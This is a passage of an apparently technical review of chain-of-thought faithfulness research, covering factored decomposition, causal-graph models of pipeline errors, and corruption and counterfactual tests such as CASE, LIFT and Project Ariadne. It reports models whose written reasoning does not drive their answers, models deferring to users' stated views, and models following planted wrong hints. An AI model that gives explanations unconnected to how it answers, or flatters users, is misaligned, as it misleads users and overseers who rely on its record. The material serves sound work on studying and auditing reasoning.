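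Isolation also removes useful information. The model sometimes wrote sub-questions that made no sense on their own, and when it received no useful answer, it repeated them without fixing them.

Lost context can even look like an improvement. In an additional test, users described themselves and their views before asking about philosophy, politics or language research. With factored decomposition, 14.7% of the answers disagreed with the user, compared with 4.7% for chain of thought and 5.2% for decomposition in one context. A model unaffected by the user's views would disagree about half the time. Radhakrishnan and colleagues do not count this as a gain in faithfulness. The sub-questions probably left out who the user was, so the model could not tell which answer the user would prefer. The model also discussed the user's views openly in its reasoning, so its deference was not hidden.

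Whether isolation improves accuracy depends on how often users mislead the system. When every question comes with a wrong hint, subtracting the losses from the averages gives 72.6% for factored decomposition, 64.7% for chain of thought and 56.5% for decomposition in one context. If a share p of questions has a wrong hint and the rest have none, chain of thought scores 86.0 − 21.3p and factored decomposition scores 81.8 − 9.2p, which are equal when p is about 0.35. Few systems receive wrong hints on a third of their questions, so most developers would give up some accuracy for a more informative record.

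A second drawback is that a false sub-answer does more damage when the final answer follows the sub-answers more closely, which is the same dependence that earns a better score on the corruption test. Suppose that one run in ten contains a natural mistake, and that natural mistakes change the answer as often as planted ones did. They would then change about 1% of all answers under chain of thought, but 3.4% under factored decomposition. An auditor may still prefer factored decomposition because the error is visible in the record, but a user who never reads the record gets a less reliable system. A builder who increases the pipeline's dependence on its sub-answers therefore has more reason to check them.

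None of these tests directly shows how the model reached its answer. Radhakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that they had no ground truth for the model's reasoning, and rely on agreement among several fairly independent tests. Lanham and colleagues designed each of their tests to rule out one kind of unfaithfulness, and they caution that passing a test does not prove that the reasoning is faithful.

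### Evidence from newer models

The closest thing to a replication on recent models gives much weaker support for factored decomposition. In *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026) reimplemented the method on Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-12B, using 100 questions designed to provoke social bias. One question describes two women on a conference panel, one of whom uses a wheelchair, and asks which of them knew her material.

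For each piece of information in a question, the study measured how much changing it shifted the model's answers and how often the model's explanations gave it as a reason. The main score is the correlation between the two, so a model scores badly if, for example, a wheelchair mentioned in the question affects its answers but never appears in its explanations. Factored decomposition raised the correlation from 0.78 to 0.83 on the smaller Qwen model, from 0.73 to 0.78 on the larger one, and from 0.62 to 0.72 on Gemma. The uncertainty intervals overlapped widely in all three cases.

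A second score measures how much an explanation helps another model predict the first model's answers to altered questions. If the predictor's accuracy is a without the explanation and b with it, the score is (b − a)/(1 − a). The score rose slightly on both Qwen models but fell from 0.10 to 0.03 on Gemma. On Qwen3.5-27B, factored decomposition also failed to reduce the number of influences that the explanations left out, although isolation should prevent such omissions. Luo and colleagues point out that the model still sees the full question when it chooses its sub-questions.

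This study used different questions, prompts and scores from the 2023 experiment, and it omitted both decomposition in one context and the truncation and corruption tests. It gives reason to doubt that the large gains of 2023 carry over to current models, but it doesn't show which part of the old result fails.

Luo and colleagues propose hiding information from the whole process instead. Their system asks the question once and has a second model list the parts of the input that the explanation doesn't cite. The system then deletes those parts and asks again in a fresh context. If the first explanation didn't cite the guess about the Secretary of State, the second attempt would not include it, even during decomposition.

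They tested this on factual questions where a planted hint had changed the model's answer. The correlation rose from 0.27 to 0.87 on Qwen3.5-9B and from 0.34 to 0.92 on Gemma-4-12B. Telling the model to ignore the user's opinion raised it to only 0.48 and 0.57. On the bias questions, combining deletion with factored decomposition gave the best scores on both Qwen models, but deletion alone was better on Gemma. Deletion can also remove a detail the question needs. If the first explanation never mentions that *Kiss and Tell* was a film, the system might delete that detail, which would make the Broadway actress a reasonable answer.

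*From Inertia to Objectivity* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a narrower kind of hiding in search agents. Models received search results and chose between opening a page and searching again. The record either showed that the model had issued the query itself or presented the same results as outside information.

All six general-purpose models rejected irrelevant results more often when the record did not present the search as their own. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026 model, correctly searched again in 200 of the 245 cases with irrelevant results, up from 166. But all six models also rejected useful results more often. DeepSeek-V4-Pro opened a page in 192 of the 209 cases where it should have, down from 199. A separate filter, given only the task, the query and the results, made 195 correct decisions in each set of cases.

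The filter made only a modest difference to complete runs. With GPT-4o on GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants, removing it lowered accuracy from 61.8% to 59.4%, a difference of four questions out of 165. Zhang and colleagues also describe a failure in which a question asked for a figure deep inside a company's annual report. The search result showed only the report's title and date, so the filter rejected the page that held the answer. The agent can often recover from such a mistake by searching again.

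Earlier mistakes are also worth hiding. *MoE-Context* (2026) tested a model on 30 questions with a failed attempt left visible. The model copied the wrong value from that attempt 26 times and answered correctly three times. When the attempt was hidden, it copied the value five times and answered correctly 16 times. All five copies occurred when a note summarising the failed attempt repeated the wrong value, and hiding the notes too eliminated the copying. A pipeline that retries the Corliss Archer question should therefore not pass along a summary such as "we found Janet Waldo, but she held no office".

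The same paper compared separate lookups, each given one file, with a single call given everything. On two-part questions, the separate lookups answered 12 of 30 correctly, and the single call answered four. Individual lookups were right in 38 of 60 cases. If their errors are independent, both parts should be right about 40% of the time, or 12 in 30. Isolation helped here, but unreliable sub-answers still limited accuracy.

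Separate contexts are now common in agents, for practical reasons as well as for faithfulness. *Context Engineering 2.0* (2025) describes how each subagent in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, has its own context window, instructions and tool permissions. This keeps material from a side task out of the main conversation.

*PARSER* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to long documents. A lead agent sees the question but never the document. It sends queries to many readers. Each reader sees one query and one chunk of text, and can decline to answer. The lead agent then uses their findings to write the next query. For the Corliss Archer question, it could ask who played Archer in the film, learn that it was Temple, and then ask all the readers about Temple's government posts. The readers don't need the full question because the lead agent can put the missing context into each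 query.

On HotpotQA questions with 7,000 to 896,000 tokens of text, this system averaged 86.8% with Qwen3.5-9B as the lead agent. The same model reading all the text at once with reasoning mode on fell from 77.3% on the shortest texts to 46.9% on the longest. Part of the gap comes from training, because Li and colleagues trained the lead agent on HotpotQA questions but did not train the full-context model. In a fairer comparison, *PARSER* scored 6.7 points higher than the best of the agents that had the same training but read the chunks in order and carried a running summary forward. The experiment measured accuracy, not faithfulness, so it supports using isolation to read long documents but doesn't show that isolation produces a faithful record.

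All these designs need a model that can write good sub-questions. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-72B usually wrote usable ones, but that weaker models are less dependable. It also concludes that decomposition cannot supply facts the model lacks. With a weak model, decomposing the question in one context may be safer, because the model can still consult the original question when a sub-question is unclear.

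## Drawing the pipeline and its errors as a causal graph

The design of a pipeline determines what information can reach each step, and a causal graph records this as variables and arrows. A developer can use the graph to trace every path by which an error could reach the final answer, and to calculate how much the error would affect that answer.

### Variables, functions and interventions

A structural causal model consists of variables, a function for each variable that the model explains, and background variables that stand for everything else. An arrow runs from one variable to another if the first is an input to the second's function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as an example. The flame depends on the gas level and the igniter, and the state of the meat depends on the flame and on whether it is on the grill. Turning the gas knob affects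 the meat only through the gas level and the flame, so no arrow runs from the knob to the meat.

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value by replacing that variable's function and leaving the others unchanged. For example, someone could pour kerosene into the grill and light it with a match. The flame no longer depends on the gas, so the arrows into it disappear, but the meat still depends on the flame. An intervention can only affect variables downstream of it, so burning kerosene doesn't turn the gas knob.

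Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, writes P(Y = y | do(X = x)) for the probability that Y would equal y if someone forced X to equal x in every case. The ordinary conditional probability, P(Y = y | X = x), covers only the cases in which X happened to equal x. An auditor can estimate the conditional probability from logs by counting how often the final answer was wrong in runs whose first sub-answer was wrong. The most direct way to estimate P(Y = y | do(X = x)) is a corruption test.

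### The pipeline's variables and arrows

Seven variables are enough for the Corliss Archer question:

- Q is the question about the film.
- H is a biasing hint, such as the user's guess that the office was Secretary of State.
- E₁ is the evidence from the search for the film's cast, and A₁ is the first sub-answer, the actress's name.
- E₂ is the evidence from the search for her career, and A₂ is the second sub-answer, her office.
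- F is the final answer.

When all the steps share one context, each sub-answer and the final answer can depend on everything written before it. The final answer is then F = f(Q, H, E₁, A₁, E₂, A₂, U), where U is a background variable for chance, such as random sampling of words. The path described in the record is Q → E₁ → A₁ → E₂ → A₂ → F. The arrow Q → F bypasses the intermediate steps, and the model can use it because f includes whatever the model learned about Shirley Temple in training.

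Designs differ in which arrows they allow. The last column of the table describes factored decomposition where an ordinary program, rather than a language model, produces the final answer from the sub-answers.

| Arrow | Single context | Factored decomposition | Factored, final answer from a program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q → F | Yes | Yes | No |
| H → F | Yes | Yes | No |
| H → A₁, H → A₂ | Yes | Only through the wording of a sub-question | Only through the wording of a sub-question |
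| A₁ → A₂ | Yes | Yes, through the name filled into the sub-question | Yes, through the name filled into the sub-question |
| A₂ → F | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Chain of thought and decomposition in one context both belong in the first column, so the same arrows were available to each. Their different scores in the 2023 comparison must therefore come from how strongly the model used each arrow.

For the Corliss Archer question, the program in the last column would copy A₂. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk et al., 2026) tested a similar arrangement with models that fill in a rubric or checklist before reaching a decision. The models often failed to update the decision when the researchers edited the checklist, but this problem largely disappeared when an external tool worked out the decision. The remedy requires a fixed rule for turning sub-answers into an answer, and many open-ended questions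 don't have one.

Whether an arrow is direct depends on which variables the graph includes. The seven variables above leave out the list of sub-questions. If a developer adds this list as D, then in factored decomposition the hint influences A₂ through the path H → D → A₂, for example when the model writes a sub-question asking when Temple was Secretary of State. A graph that omits both D and the arrow H → A₂ would wrongly imply that isolation blocks the hint completely.

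Developers also have to decide which earlier steps a later one depends on. *CausalFlow* (2026), a method for repairing failed agent runs, treats each step as dependent on all the steps before it, but its software logs only some of these links, such as the one from a tool call to its response. *Project Ariadne* (2026) defines the final answer as a function of the query and the complete reasoning trace, so its model includes the bypass.

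### Three faults behind the same record

Suppose the second sub-answer and the final answer are both "Secretary of State". The error could have arisen in several ways.

The function for A₂ may have failed. In that case, the search found Temple's biography, the model misread it, and the mistake carried over into the final answer. The arrows are all as the developer intended, and the repair is to make that one step more reliable.

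Alternatively, the final answer may have come through the bypass. In that case, the recomposing model recalled the wrong office from training and would have given it whatever A₂ contained, so it is a coincidence that A₂ is also wrong. Steps that don't influence the final answer are common in the long traces of reasoning models. According to *ReasoningFlow* (2026), 79.6% of erroneous steps had no connection to the final answer, and only 14.4% led to a wrong answer.

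The third possibility is a common cause, a variable with arrows to both the step and the answer. If the user guessed "Secretary of State", the model may have copied the guess separately into A₂ and F. The record then looks consistent because A₂ and F share a source. If the guess has an arrow only to A₂, it still reaches F, but through A₂.

Two interventions help to tell these faults apart.

| Fault | Effect on F of correcting A₂ | Effect on F of removing the hint |
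|---|---|---|
| The function for A₂ fails | Becomes correct | None |
| F comes through the bypass from Q | None | None |
| The hint shapes A₂ only | Becomes correct | Probably becomes correct |
| The hint shapes A₂ and F separately | Little or none | Probably becomes correct |

A common cause need not appear in the prompt. One example is the early leaning towards an answer that Cox and colleagues found. Removing the user's hint would not remove this leaning. In a graph, it is a hidden variable with arrows to A₂ and F, which causal modellers often draw as a double-headed arrow between the two.

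A single error can also spread along more than one path. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) studied models with long-term memory, in which a mistake can persist through stored memory or through later questions that build on it. Repairing the memory path reduced the spread more than repairing the question path did, but nearly eliminating it required repairing both.

### A worked example

In an illustrative example of how the arrows combine, the first sub-answer is wrong in 10% of runs. The second is wrong 10% of the time when the first is correct and 95% of the time when it is wrong, because a search for Janet Waldo's government career will rarely find Temple's office. The final answer follows the second sub-answer 80% of the time. Otherwise it comes from a bypass that is wrong 40% of the time.

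The overall error rate takes two lines to calculate:

P(A₂ wrong) = 0.90 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.185

P(F wrong) = 0.80 × 0.185 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.228

To find the effect of the first sub-answer, A₁, we set it to correct or wrong instead of letting it be wrong 10% of the time, and leave the other numbers unchanged. The final error rate is 0.80 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 16% when A₁ is set to correct, and 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 84% when it is set to wrong.

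| | No intervention | do(A₁ correct) | do(A₁ wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second sub-answer wrong | 18.5% | 10% | 95% |
| Final answer wrong | 22.8% | 16% | 84% |
| Final answer wrong if it always uses the bypass | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The pipeline in the last row could print exactly the same sub-answers as the other pipeline, but changing them would not affect its final answer.

The 68-point difference between 84% and 16% equals the effect of the first sub-answer on the second (95 − 10 = 85 points) multiplied by 80%, the share of runs in which the final answer follows the second sub-answer. A step with a weak effect on the next one therefore limits how much earlier steps can affect the final answer.

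The calculation also helps us decide what to repair. A perfect first step would lower the error rate from 22.8% to 16%. Removing the bypass, so that the final answer always followed A₂, would lower it only to 18.5%. Doing both would lower it to 10%, the error rate of the second step when its input is correct.

Removing the bypass helps here only because the bypass is less accurate than the sub-answers. If the bypass were wrong 10% of the time, as it might be for an actress as famous as Temple, the pipeline's error rate would be 16.8%, and removing the bypass would raise it to 18.5%.

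For longer chains, the choice of arrows greatly changes the predicted failure probability. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* offers a rough formula in which every earlier error adds directly to the risk at each later step. If a step fails with probability q when everything before it is correct, and c measures the effect of earlier errors, the failure probability at step t is about q(1 + c)^(t − 1). The example above corresponds to q = 0.10 and c = 0.85, which gives the same 18.5% at the second step. The formula gives 63% at the fourth step and an impossible 117% at the fifth. The paper says the formula is valid only while the probabilities stay below one, and it does not fit c to data. If each step instead depends only on the one just before it, the same values of q and c give 32% at the fourth step and 37% at the fifth.

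### Why logs can mislead

In the example, an auditor could have read the 16% and 84% straight from the logs only because the first sub-answer and the final answer had no common cause.

Suppose the pipeline that always uses the bypass gets half of its questions about famous people and half about obscure ones. For famous people, the first sub-answer is wrong 2% of the time and the bypass is wrong 10% of the time. For obscure people, these figures are 18% and 70%. The averages are still 10% and 40%. But most runs with a wrong first sub-answer now concern obscure people, so the final answer is wrong in 64% of them, compared with 37% of runs where the first sub-answer is correct. In the logs, the final answer therefore appears to depend on the first sub-answer, although changing that sub-answer would have no effect on it.

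Here an auditor who recorded how famous each person was could compare runs about equally famous people, and the gap would vanish. That works only if the auditor already suspects that fame matters. Pearl argues that statistical methods alone cannot detect or correct this kind of bias, because any correction rests on a causal assumption. Intervening avoids the problem because the auditor can choose which runs get a wrong sub-answer regardless of how famous the person is.

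### Four structures in real models

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, used interventions to find out which arrows models actually rely on. Their graphs have three variables: the instruction Z, the chain of thought X and the answer Y. They distinguish four structures:

- In a **causal chain**, Z → X → Y, the instruction affects the answer only through the reasoning. This is their ideal.
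- In a **common cause** structure, Z affects both X and Y, but X does not affect Y. The reasoning only explains an answer that the model reached in some other way.
- In **full connection**, Z affects X, and both affect Y.
- In **isolation**, neither Z nor X affects Y, so the answer comes directly from the question itself or from chance.

They tested the arrow from reasoning to answer by keeping the instruction fixed and replacing the model's reasoning with either perfect reasoning or a corrupted version. For math problems, they corrupted the reasoning by replacing its numbers with random ones, and for logic problems, they negated the last third of its statements. They tested the arrow from instruction to answer by keeping the reasoning fixed and either rewording the instruction or adding a wrong suggested answer. They drew an arrow if accuracy changed significantly (p < 0.01) under McNemar's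 test, which compares results on the same questions.

The table gives the accuracy of GPT-3.5 Turbo on three of the six tasks.

| Condition | Addition | Word problems (GSM8K) | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own reasoning | 78.2% | 74.2% | 45.4% |
| Perfect reasoning | 76.8% | 100% | 63.8% |
| Corrupted reasoning | 76.4% | 1.8% | 0% |
| Own reasoning, reworded instruction | 53.2% | 74.2% | 48.8% |
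| Own reasoning, wrong suggestion | 22.8% | 74.6% | 41.2% |
| Perfect reasoning, wrong suggestion | 19.8% | 100% | 48.8% |
| Structure | Common cause | Causal chain | Full connection |

On word problems, the model followed whatever reasoning it received and ignored the wrong suggestion. On addition, it followed the wrong suggestion and ignored the reasoning, so its accuracy fell to about 20% even when it was given a perfect worked solution. Bao and colleagues also checked the model's own reasoning on addition and found that 65% of all responses combined wrong steps with a correct answer. For the stronger GPT-4, the figure was 74%.

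Across four models and six tasks, there were four causal chains, five common-cause structures, ten full connections and five cases of isolation. All four chains came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, not the two Llama 2 models. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised the average effect of the reasoning on GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy from 20.8 to 25.1 points and lowered that of the instruction from 12.2 to 5.9.

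The labels are less informative than they look, because they show whether an effect is statistically significant but not how large it is. On the logic dataset FOLIO, corrupting the reasoning lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy by only 9 points, but this was enough for the label "causal chain". The wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by 2.5 points on FOLIO, which did not count as an arrow, whereas a drop of 1.7 points on ProofWriter, another logic dataset, did. Sample size may explain the difference, since FOLIO supplied 204 questions and ProofWriter 600. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that the classification depends on significance and that every model mixes reasoning with explaining to some extent.

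Their instruction variable also covers less than Q does in a pipeline, because they changed the wording around a question and added suggestions but kept the question itself constant. A model that remembered from training that Temple was Chief of Protocol could ignore both changes, and the test would detect no bypass.

### The follow-up on reasoning models

*Correlation or Causation* (Fu, Bao and colleagues, 2025) repeated the analysis with reasoning models, which write a long exploratory passage before their final explanation, and added this passage to the graph as a fourth variable, called thinking. Five ordinary models showed a causal chain in 30% of model-task pairs, and five reasoning models in 63%. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B each showed one on five of six tasks. Three smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's output each showed one on only three, the same as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct,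 an ordinary model.

Fu and colleagues attribute the difference to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards a model when an automatic check finds its final answer correct. When they trained a small Qwen model this way, the number of causal chains rose from one to four out of six, but the underlying effects changed only modestly. The average relative effect of the reasoning (the drop in accuracy as a share of the largest possible drop) fell slightly, from 61.2% to 58.7%, and that of the instruction fell from 7.5% to 5.5%. On one logic task, a fall in the instruction's effect from 3.1% to 1.9% was enough to change the result from full connection to a causal chain. The training therefore seems to have made the model harder to mislead without making it rely more on its reasoning.

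Seven of the 24 model-task pairs in the first study have a different label in the follow-up. GPT-4 on word problems, for example, went from causal chain to isolation. The follow-up dropped the tests with perfect reasoning and reworded instructions, which probably explains part of the change. There, corrupting GPT-4's reasoning lowered accuracy only from 94.6% to 93.2%. Fu and colleagues interpret isolation as memorisation, but GPT-4 may have noticed the wrong numbers and corrected them.

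The thinking variable matters to anyone who reads only the final explanation. Scrambling DeepSeek-R1's thinking had no significant effect on its answers on any of the six tasks, while corrupting its explanation had a significant effect on all of them. QwQ-32B's thinking affected its answers on four tasks. Fu and colleagues still classify the structure as a chain when the answer depends on the thinking. But if a product hides the thinking from its users, an arrow from thinking to answer bypasses the explanation they see.

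### Training a model towards the chain

In *CASE*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) try to give a model the causal chain, rather than measure which structure it already has. They call a model faithful if its answer y depends on the instruction z only through the reasoning x, or p(y | z, x) = p(y | x). They use special training data and restrict what the model can read while it answers.

The training uses four sets of examples:

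1. The standard set has an instruction, correct reasoning and the correct answer.
2. The counterfactual set keeps the instruction but pairs it with reasoning for a different answer, along with that answer. The model can't predict both this answer and the standard one unless it uses the reasoning.
3. The biased set keeps the correct reasoning and answer but adds a wrong suggestion to the instruction, such as "An MIT professor believes the answer is" followed by a wrong option.
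4. The empty set removes the question and keeps the reasoning and answer.

On the standard set, the model learns to produce both the reasoning and the answer. On the other three, the training loss covers only the answer, so the model learns to follow the reasoning it receives without learning to write false reasoning.

After training, the model can attend to the instruction while it writes its reasoning. When it then writes the answer, an attention mask gives the instruction's tokens zero weight, so the answer can depend directly only on the reasoning and the part of the answer already written.

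Wang and colleagues tested CASE on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and four question datasets. On easy science questions, replacing the whole chain of thought with dots changed 4% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers without CASE and 64% with it. Replacing the question while keeping the reasoning changed 36% of answers without CASE and 0.2% with it. Accuracy rose from 92.2% to 94.4% with CASE. CASE had a higher combined faithfulness score than every competing method in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. Most of the improvement came from the mask. On the easy science questions, the combined score was 0.17 for the original model, 0.22 with training alone, 0.63 with the mask alone and 0.65 with both.

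Complete separation is much harder. One obstacle is that a question usually has one correct answer but many valid lines of reasoning. Wang and colleagues warn that requiring the reasoning alone to determine the answer from the start may produce poor reasoning that merely states the answer. For example, a chain of thought containing only the words "Chief of Protocol" would meet this requirement.

The mask also leaves open an indirect path from the question to the answer. The model could see the question when it wrote the reasoning, so its internal states at the reasoning tokens can retain information about the question that the visible words don't contain. The model can still use these states when it answers. Wang and colleagues count this information as part of the reasoning, but a person who reads only the words can't check it.

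Deleting the question before the model answers would close this path, but it gave worse results. On the easy science questions, the combined score fell from 0.65 to 0.37, with accuracy at 93.8%. The researchers attribute this to deletion replacing the internal states that formed while the question was in context, which the mask preserves. Developers who use a model through an API can usually delete text but can't change the attention mask, so deletion may be their only option.

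Finally, the model needs part of the question to know what kind of answer to give, so the method leaves the options visible in multiple-choice questions. Hiding all of a true-or-false question would hide the claim the model has to judge, so Wang and colleagues masked only 80% of it. On StrategyQA, a dataset of such questions, the share of answers that changed when they replaced the question actually rose for two of the three models, from 38% to 48% for Llama and from 20% to 37% for Qwen3-8B. Pipelines have the same problem. A recomposing model that sees only "Shirley Temple" and "Chief of Protocol" can't tell which to return, but if it sees the full question, it can bypass the sub-answers again.

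### What the graph assumes

Any result from a causal graph depends on whether its variables and arrows match the system. In *Unveiling and Causalizing CoT*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) use a separate variable for each reasoning step and let it depend on selected earlier steps, which suits a pipeline where some sub-questions don't depend on others. They estimate the arrows by asking a language model to score the influence of the earlier steps out of 100, rather than by changing a step and rerunning the later ones. Such a score shows which steps ought to matter to the next one, so a model could give the sub-answer "Shirley Temple" a high score even in a pipeline that ignores its sub-answers.

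They also assume that no unobserved variable confounds the effect of one step on another. Choosing interventions at random protects against this, but the protection can fail if the auditor then discards some runs. Many faithfulness tests keep only questions that the model originally answered correctly. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) shows how this can bias the result. Good reasoning and a shortcut can each produce a correct answer, so a correct answer is a collider, a variable with arrows from two or more causes. Keeping only correct answers makes these causes appear related even if they are independent.

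In the worked example, the final answer uses the bypass in 20% of runs, whether or not the second sub-answer is right. Among runs with a correct final answer, it uses the bypass in 13% of those with a correct second sub-answer and in all of those with a wrong one. The bypass produces 15.5% of all correct final answers, so an auditor who kept only those runs would underestimate how often it is used. If the bypass were more accurate than the sub-answers, the auditor would overestimate it. The paper derives the collider effect mathematically but could not test it on its runs with neutral prompts, because it detected no use of shortcuts in them.

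The remaining assumption is that an intervention leaves every other function unchanged. This is easy to satisfy with a gas grill, but a language model reads the altered step and may react to the alteration itself. Bao and colleagues found that when they mixed up the names in a chain of thought or reordered its steps, models usually ignored the altered reasoning and started a new line. Negating statements at the beginning or in the middle had little effect, so the researchers altered only the end. Their arrows from reasoning to answer on logic tasks therefore show that the last third of the reasoning mattered, but may reveal little about the rest.

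Replacing "Shirley Temple" with "Janet Waldo" also changes the name. Suppose the result looks suspicious and the recomposing model therefore follows the second sub-answer only 50% of the time instead of 80%. The error rate with a wrong first sub-answer would then be 0.50 × 0.95 + 0.50 × 0.40, or 67.5%, instead of 84%. The measured effect would be 51.5 points, compared with 68 in normal runs.

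## Testing whether the final answer depends on a step

A causal graph shows which steps could affect the final answer. To find out whether a particular step does affect it, an auditor has to change that step, let the pipeline continue and compare the new answer with the original. The corruption test of 2023 is one version of this test. Later versions differ in what replaces the step, what happens to the steps after it and how the auditor compares the answers, and each choice changes what the result means.

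### The procedure

For the Corliss Archer question, a test runs as follows:

1. **Choose a step.** The auditor takes a finished run and picks a step, here the first sub-answer, "Shirley Temple".
2. **Replace it.** The replacement, or counterfactual, can be a plausible false answer ("Janet Waldo"), a negation ("Shirley Temple did not portray Corliss Archer") or an irrelevant fact.
3. **Deal with the later steps.** The auditor can have the pipeline write them again, keep them as they were, or delete them.
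4. **Compare.** The auditor checks whether the final answer has changed, or measures how much less probable the original answer has become.

A model's output is partly random, so its answer can change even when the record hasn't. Rerunning the unaltered record a few times shows how often this happens.

The third choice has the largest effect on what the test measures.

| Later steps | Record after the change | What the comparison measures |
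|---|---|---|
| Written again | "Janet Waldo", then whatever the pipeline finds about her career | The step's whole effect, including its effect through later steps |
| Kept | "Janet Waldo", then "Shirley Temple was Chief of Protocol" | Only the effect that does not pass through later steps |
| Deleted, along with the step itself | Only what came before the step | Whether the answer needs this step or anything after it |

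Keeping the later steps unchanged can make a good pipeline look bad. If the final answer properly follows the second sub-answer, changing only the first should have no effect and the score should be near zero, because the second is still "Chief of Protocol".

### Measuring a partial effect

Comparing answers misses changes too small to alter the answer. Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, measure the change in the original answer's log-probability instead. For step i, the score is

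s_i = log p(a | q, r) − log p(a | q, r⁽ⁱ⁾)

where q is the question, a is the original answer, r is the original reasoning and r⁽ⁱ⁾ is the reasoning after the replacement. A score of s means that the original answer has become e^s times less likely. Suppose the probability of "Chief of Protocol" falls from 0.90 to 0.60 when Waldo replaces Temple. The model would still give the same answer, so a simple comparison would find no effect, but the score is log(0.90/0.60), or about 0.41.

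LIFT picks its replacements automatically from a collection of equations and Wikidata facts. It finds the group of facts closest in topic to the original step, takes the fact in that group least similar to the step, and has the model rewrite it in the step's style. For the main score, the model then regenerates the later steps. Swaroop and colleagues also report versions of the score that keep or delete those steps. The table gives average scores for comparison models, which they fine-tuned only on final answers.

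| Later steps | Mistral-7B, word problems (GSM8K) | Mistral-7B, StrategyQA | Qwen3-8B, word problems (GSM8K) | Qwen3-8B, StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written again | 1.16 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.09 |
| Kept | 1.10 | 0.03 | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| Deleted | 3.95 | 0.21 | 3.47 | 0.15 |

When Mistral-7B solved word problems, replacing a step in its reasoning made its original answer about 3.2 times less likely. On StrategyQA, whose yes/no questions about facts are much closer to the Corliss Archer question, replacing a step made the original answer only 1.07 times less likely. Writing out the reasoning also helped less on StrategyQA, where it raised accuracy from 72% to 77%, compared with 8% to 50% on the word problems.

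Keeping the later steps isn't always the more conservative version of the test, though Swaroop and colleagues describe it that way. On SVAMP, a set of simpler word problems, Mistral-7B scored 2.05 with the later steps kept and 1.04 with them rewritten. A model that rewrites its later steps may recover from the change to the earlier one, so the rewriting version can understate how much the original run relied on that step.

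LIFT trains models on runs in which the replacement disrupted the answer. On StrategyQA, Mistral-7B's main score was 0.72 after this training, against 0.07 for the comparison model. The training teaches a model to continue from a planted fact, so it should do better on a test that plants facts. But the deletion score, which involves no planted fact, was also higher, at 0.64 against 0.21, so the model seems to rely more on its own steps. Swaroop and colleagues report no significant difference in accuracy, although Mistral-7B solved 41% of the word problems after this training, against 50% for the comparison model, and the two uncertainty intervals do not overlap. A model that continues from planted facts may also be undesirable, since some of the facts in a real pipeline will be wrong.

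### Direct and indirect effects

A change to the question can alter the answer along two routes. The indirect effect passes through the reasoning, and the direct effect bypasses it. Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, separate the two by mixing questions with reasoning written for other questions. Let X₀ be the original question and R₀ its reasoning, and let X₁ be an altered question with reasoning R₁. If Y₀₁ is the answer to question X₀ given reasoning R₁, and so on, then

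indirect effect = accuracy(Y₀₀) − accuracy(Y₀₁)

direct effect = accuracy(Y₀₀) − accuracy(Y₁₀)

For the Corliss Archer question, X₁ could ask about the woman who voiced the character on the radio, and the reasoning that goes with it would be about Janet Waldo. The indirect effect is the drop in accuracy when the model gets the film question with the Waldo reasoning. The direct effect is the drop when it gets the radio question with the Temple reasoning and "Chief of Protocol" still counts as the correct answer.

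In the illustrative pipeline used earlier, the final answer follows the second sub-answer 80% of the time and otherwise comes from a bypass that is right 60% of the time. With the original question and correct sub-answers, the final answer is right in 92% of runs. With the wrong sub-answers, it is right only when it comes from the bypass, so accuracy falls to 12% and the indirect effect is 80 points. With the altered question and the original sub-answers, the pipeline still gives "Chief of Protocol" in 80% of runs (assuming the bypass never does), so the direct effect is 12 points.

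Paul and colleagues measured these effects in twelve models, all now several generations old. On word problems, ChatGPT had an indirect effect of 56.3 points and a direct effect of 1.0, while GPT-4 had an indirect effect of 21.0 and a direct effect of 30.0. GPT-4 treated the altered steps as mistakes and corrected them, so a low indirect effect is as ambiguous as an unchanged answer in the corruption test.

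The indirect effect was smaller on problems that took more steps to solve.

| Reasoning steps | Llama 3 70B | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.9 | 65.6 |
| 3 | 50.3 | 53.9 |
| 4 | 43.2 | 61.2 |
| 5 | 41.8 | 55.0 |
| 6 | 37.5 | 21.0 |
| 7 | 0.0 | 25.0 |

Paul and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning is less faithful. The decline is steady for Llama but not for ChatGPT, which scores higher at four steps than at three. Lower accuracy on longer problems is a simpler explanation for part of the decline, because the indirect effect can't exceed accuracy with the original reasoning. If a model solves only a quarter of the seven-step problems, its indirect effect on them is at most 25 points, however closely it follows its steps.

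### Audits from 2026

*Project Ariadne* applied the replacement test to an agent built on GPT-4o. It reversed the logic of the first reasoning step, had the agent continue from there, and asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to rate the similarity of the two final answers from 0 to 1. It counted a violation when the answers were nearly identical despite a strong contradiction. The violation rate was 92% for general knowledge, 96% for science and 20% for mathematics. In one run, the agent continued from the premise that humans do not cause climate change, yet its answer scored 0.97 for similarity to the original.

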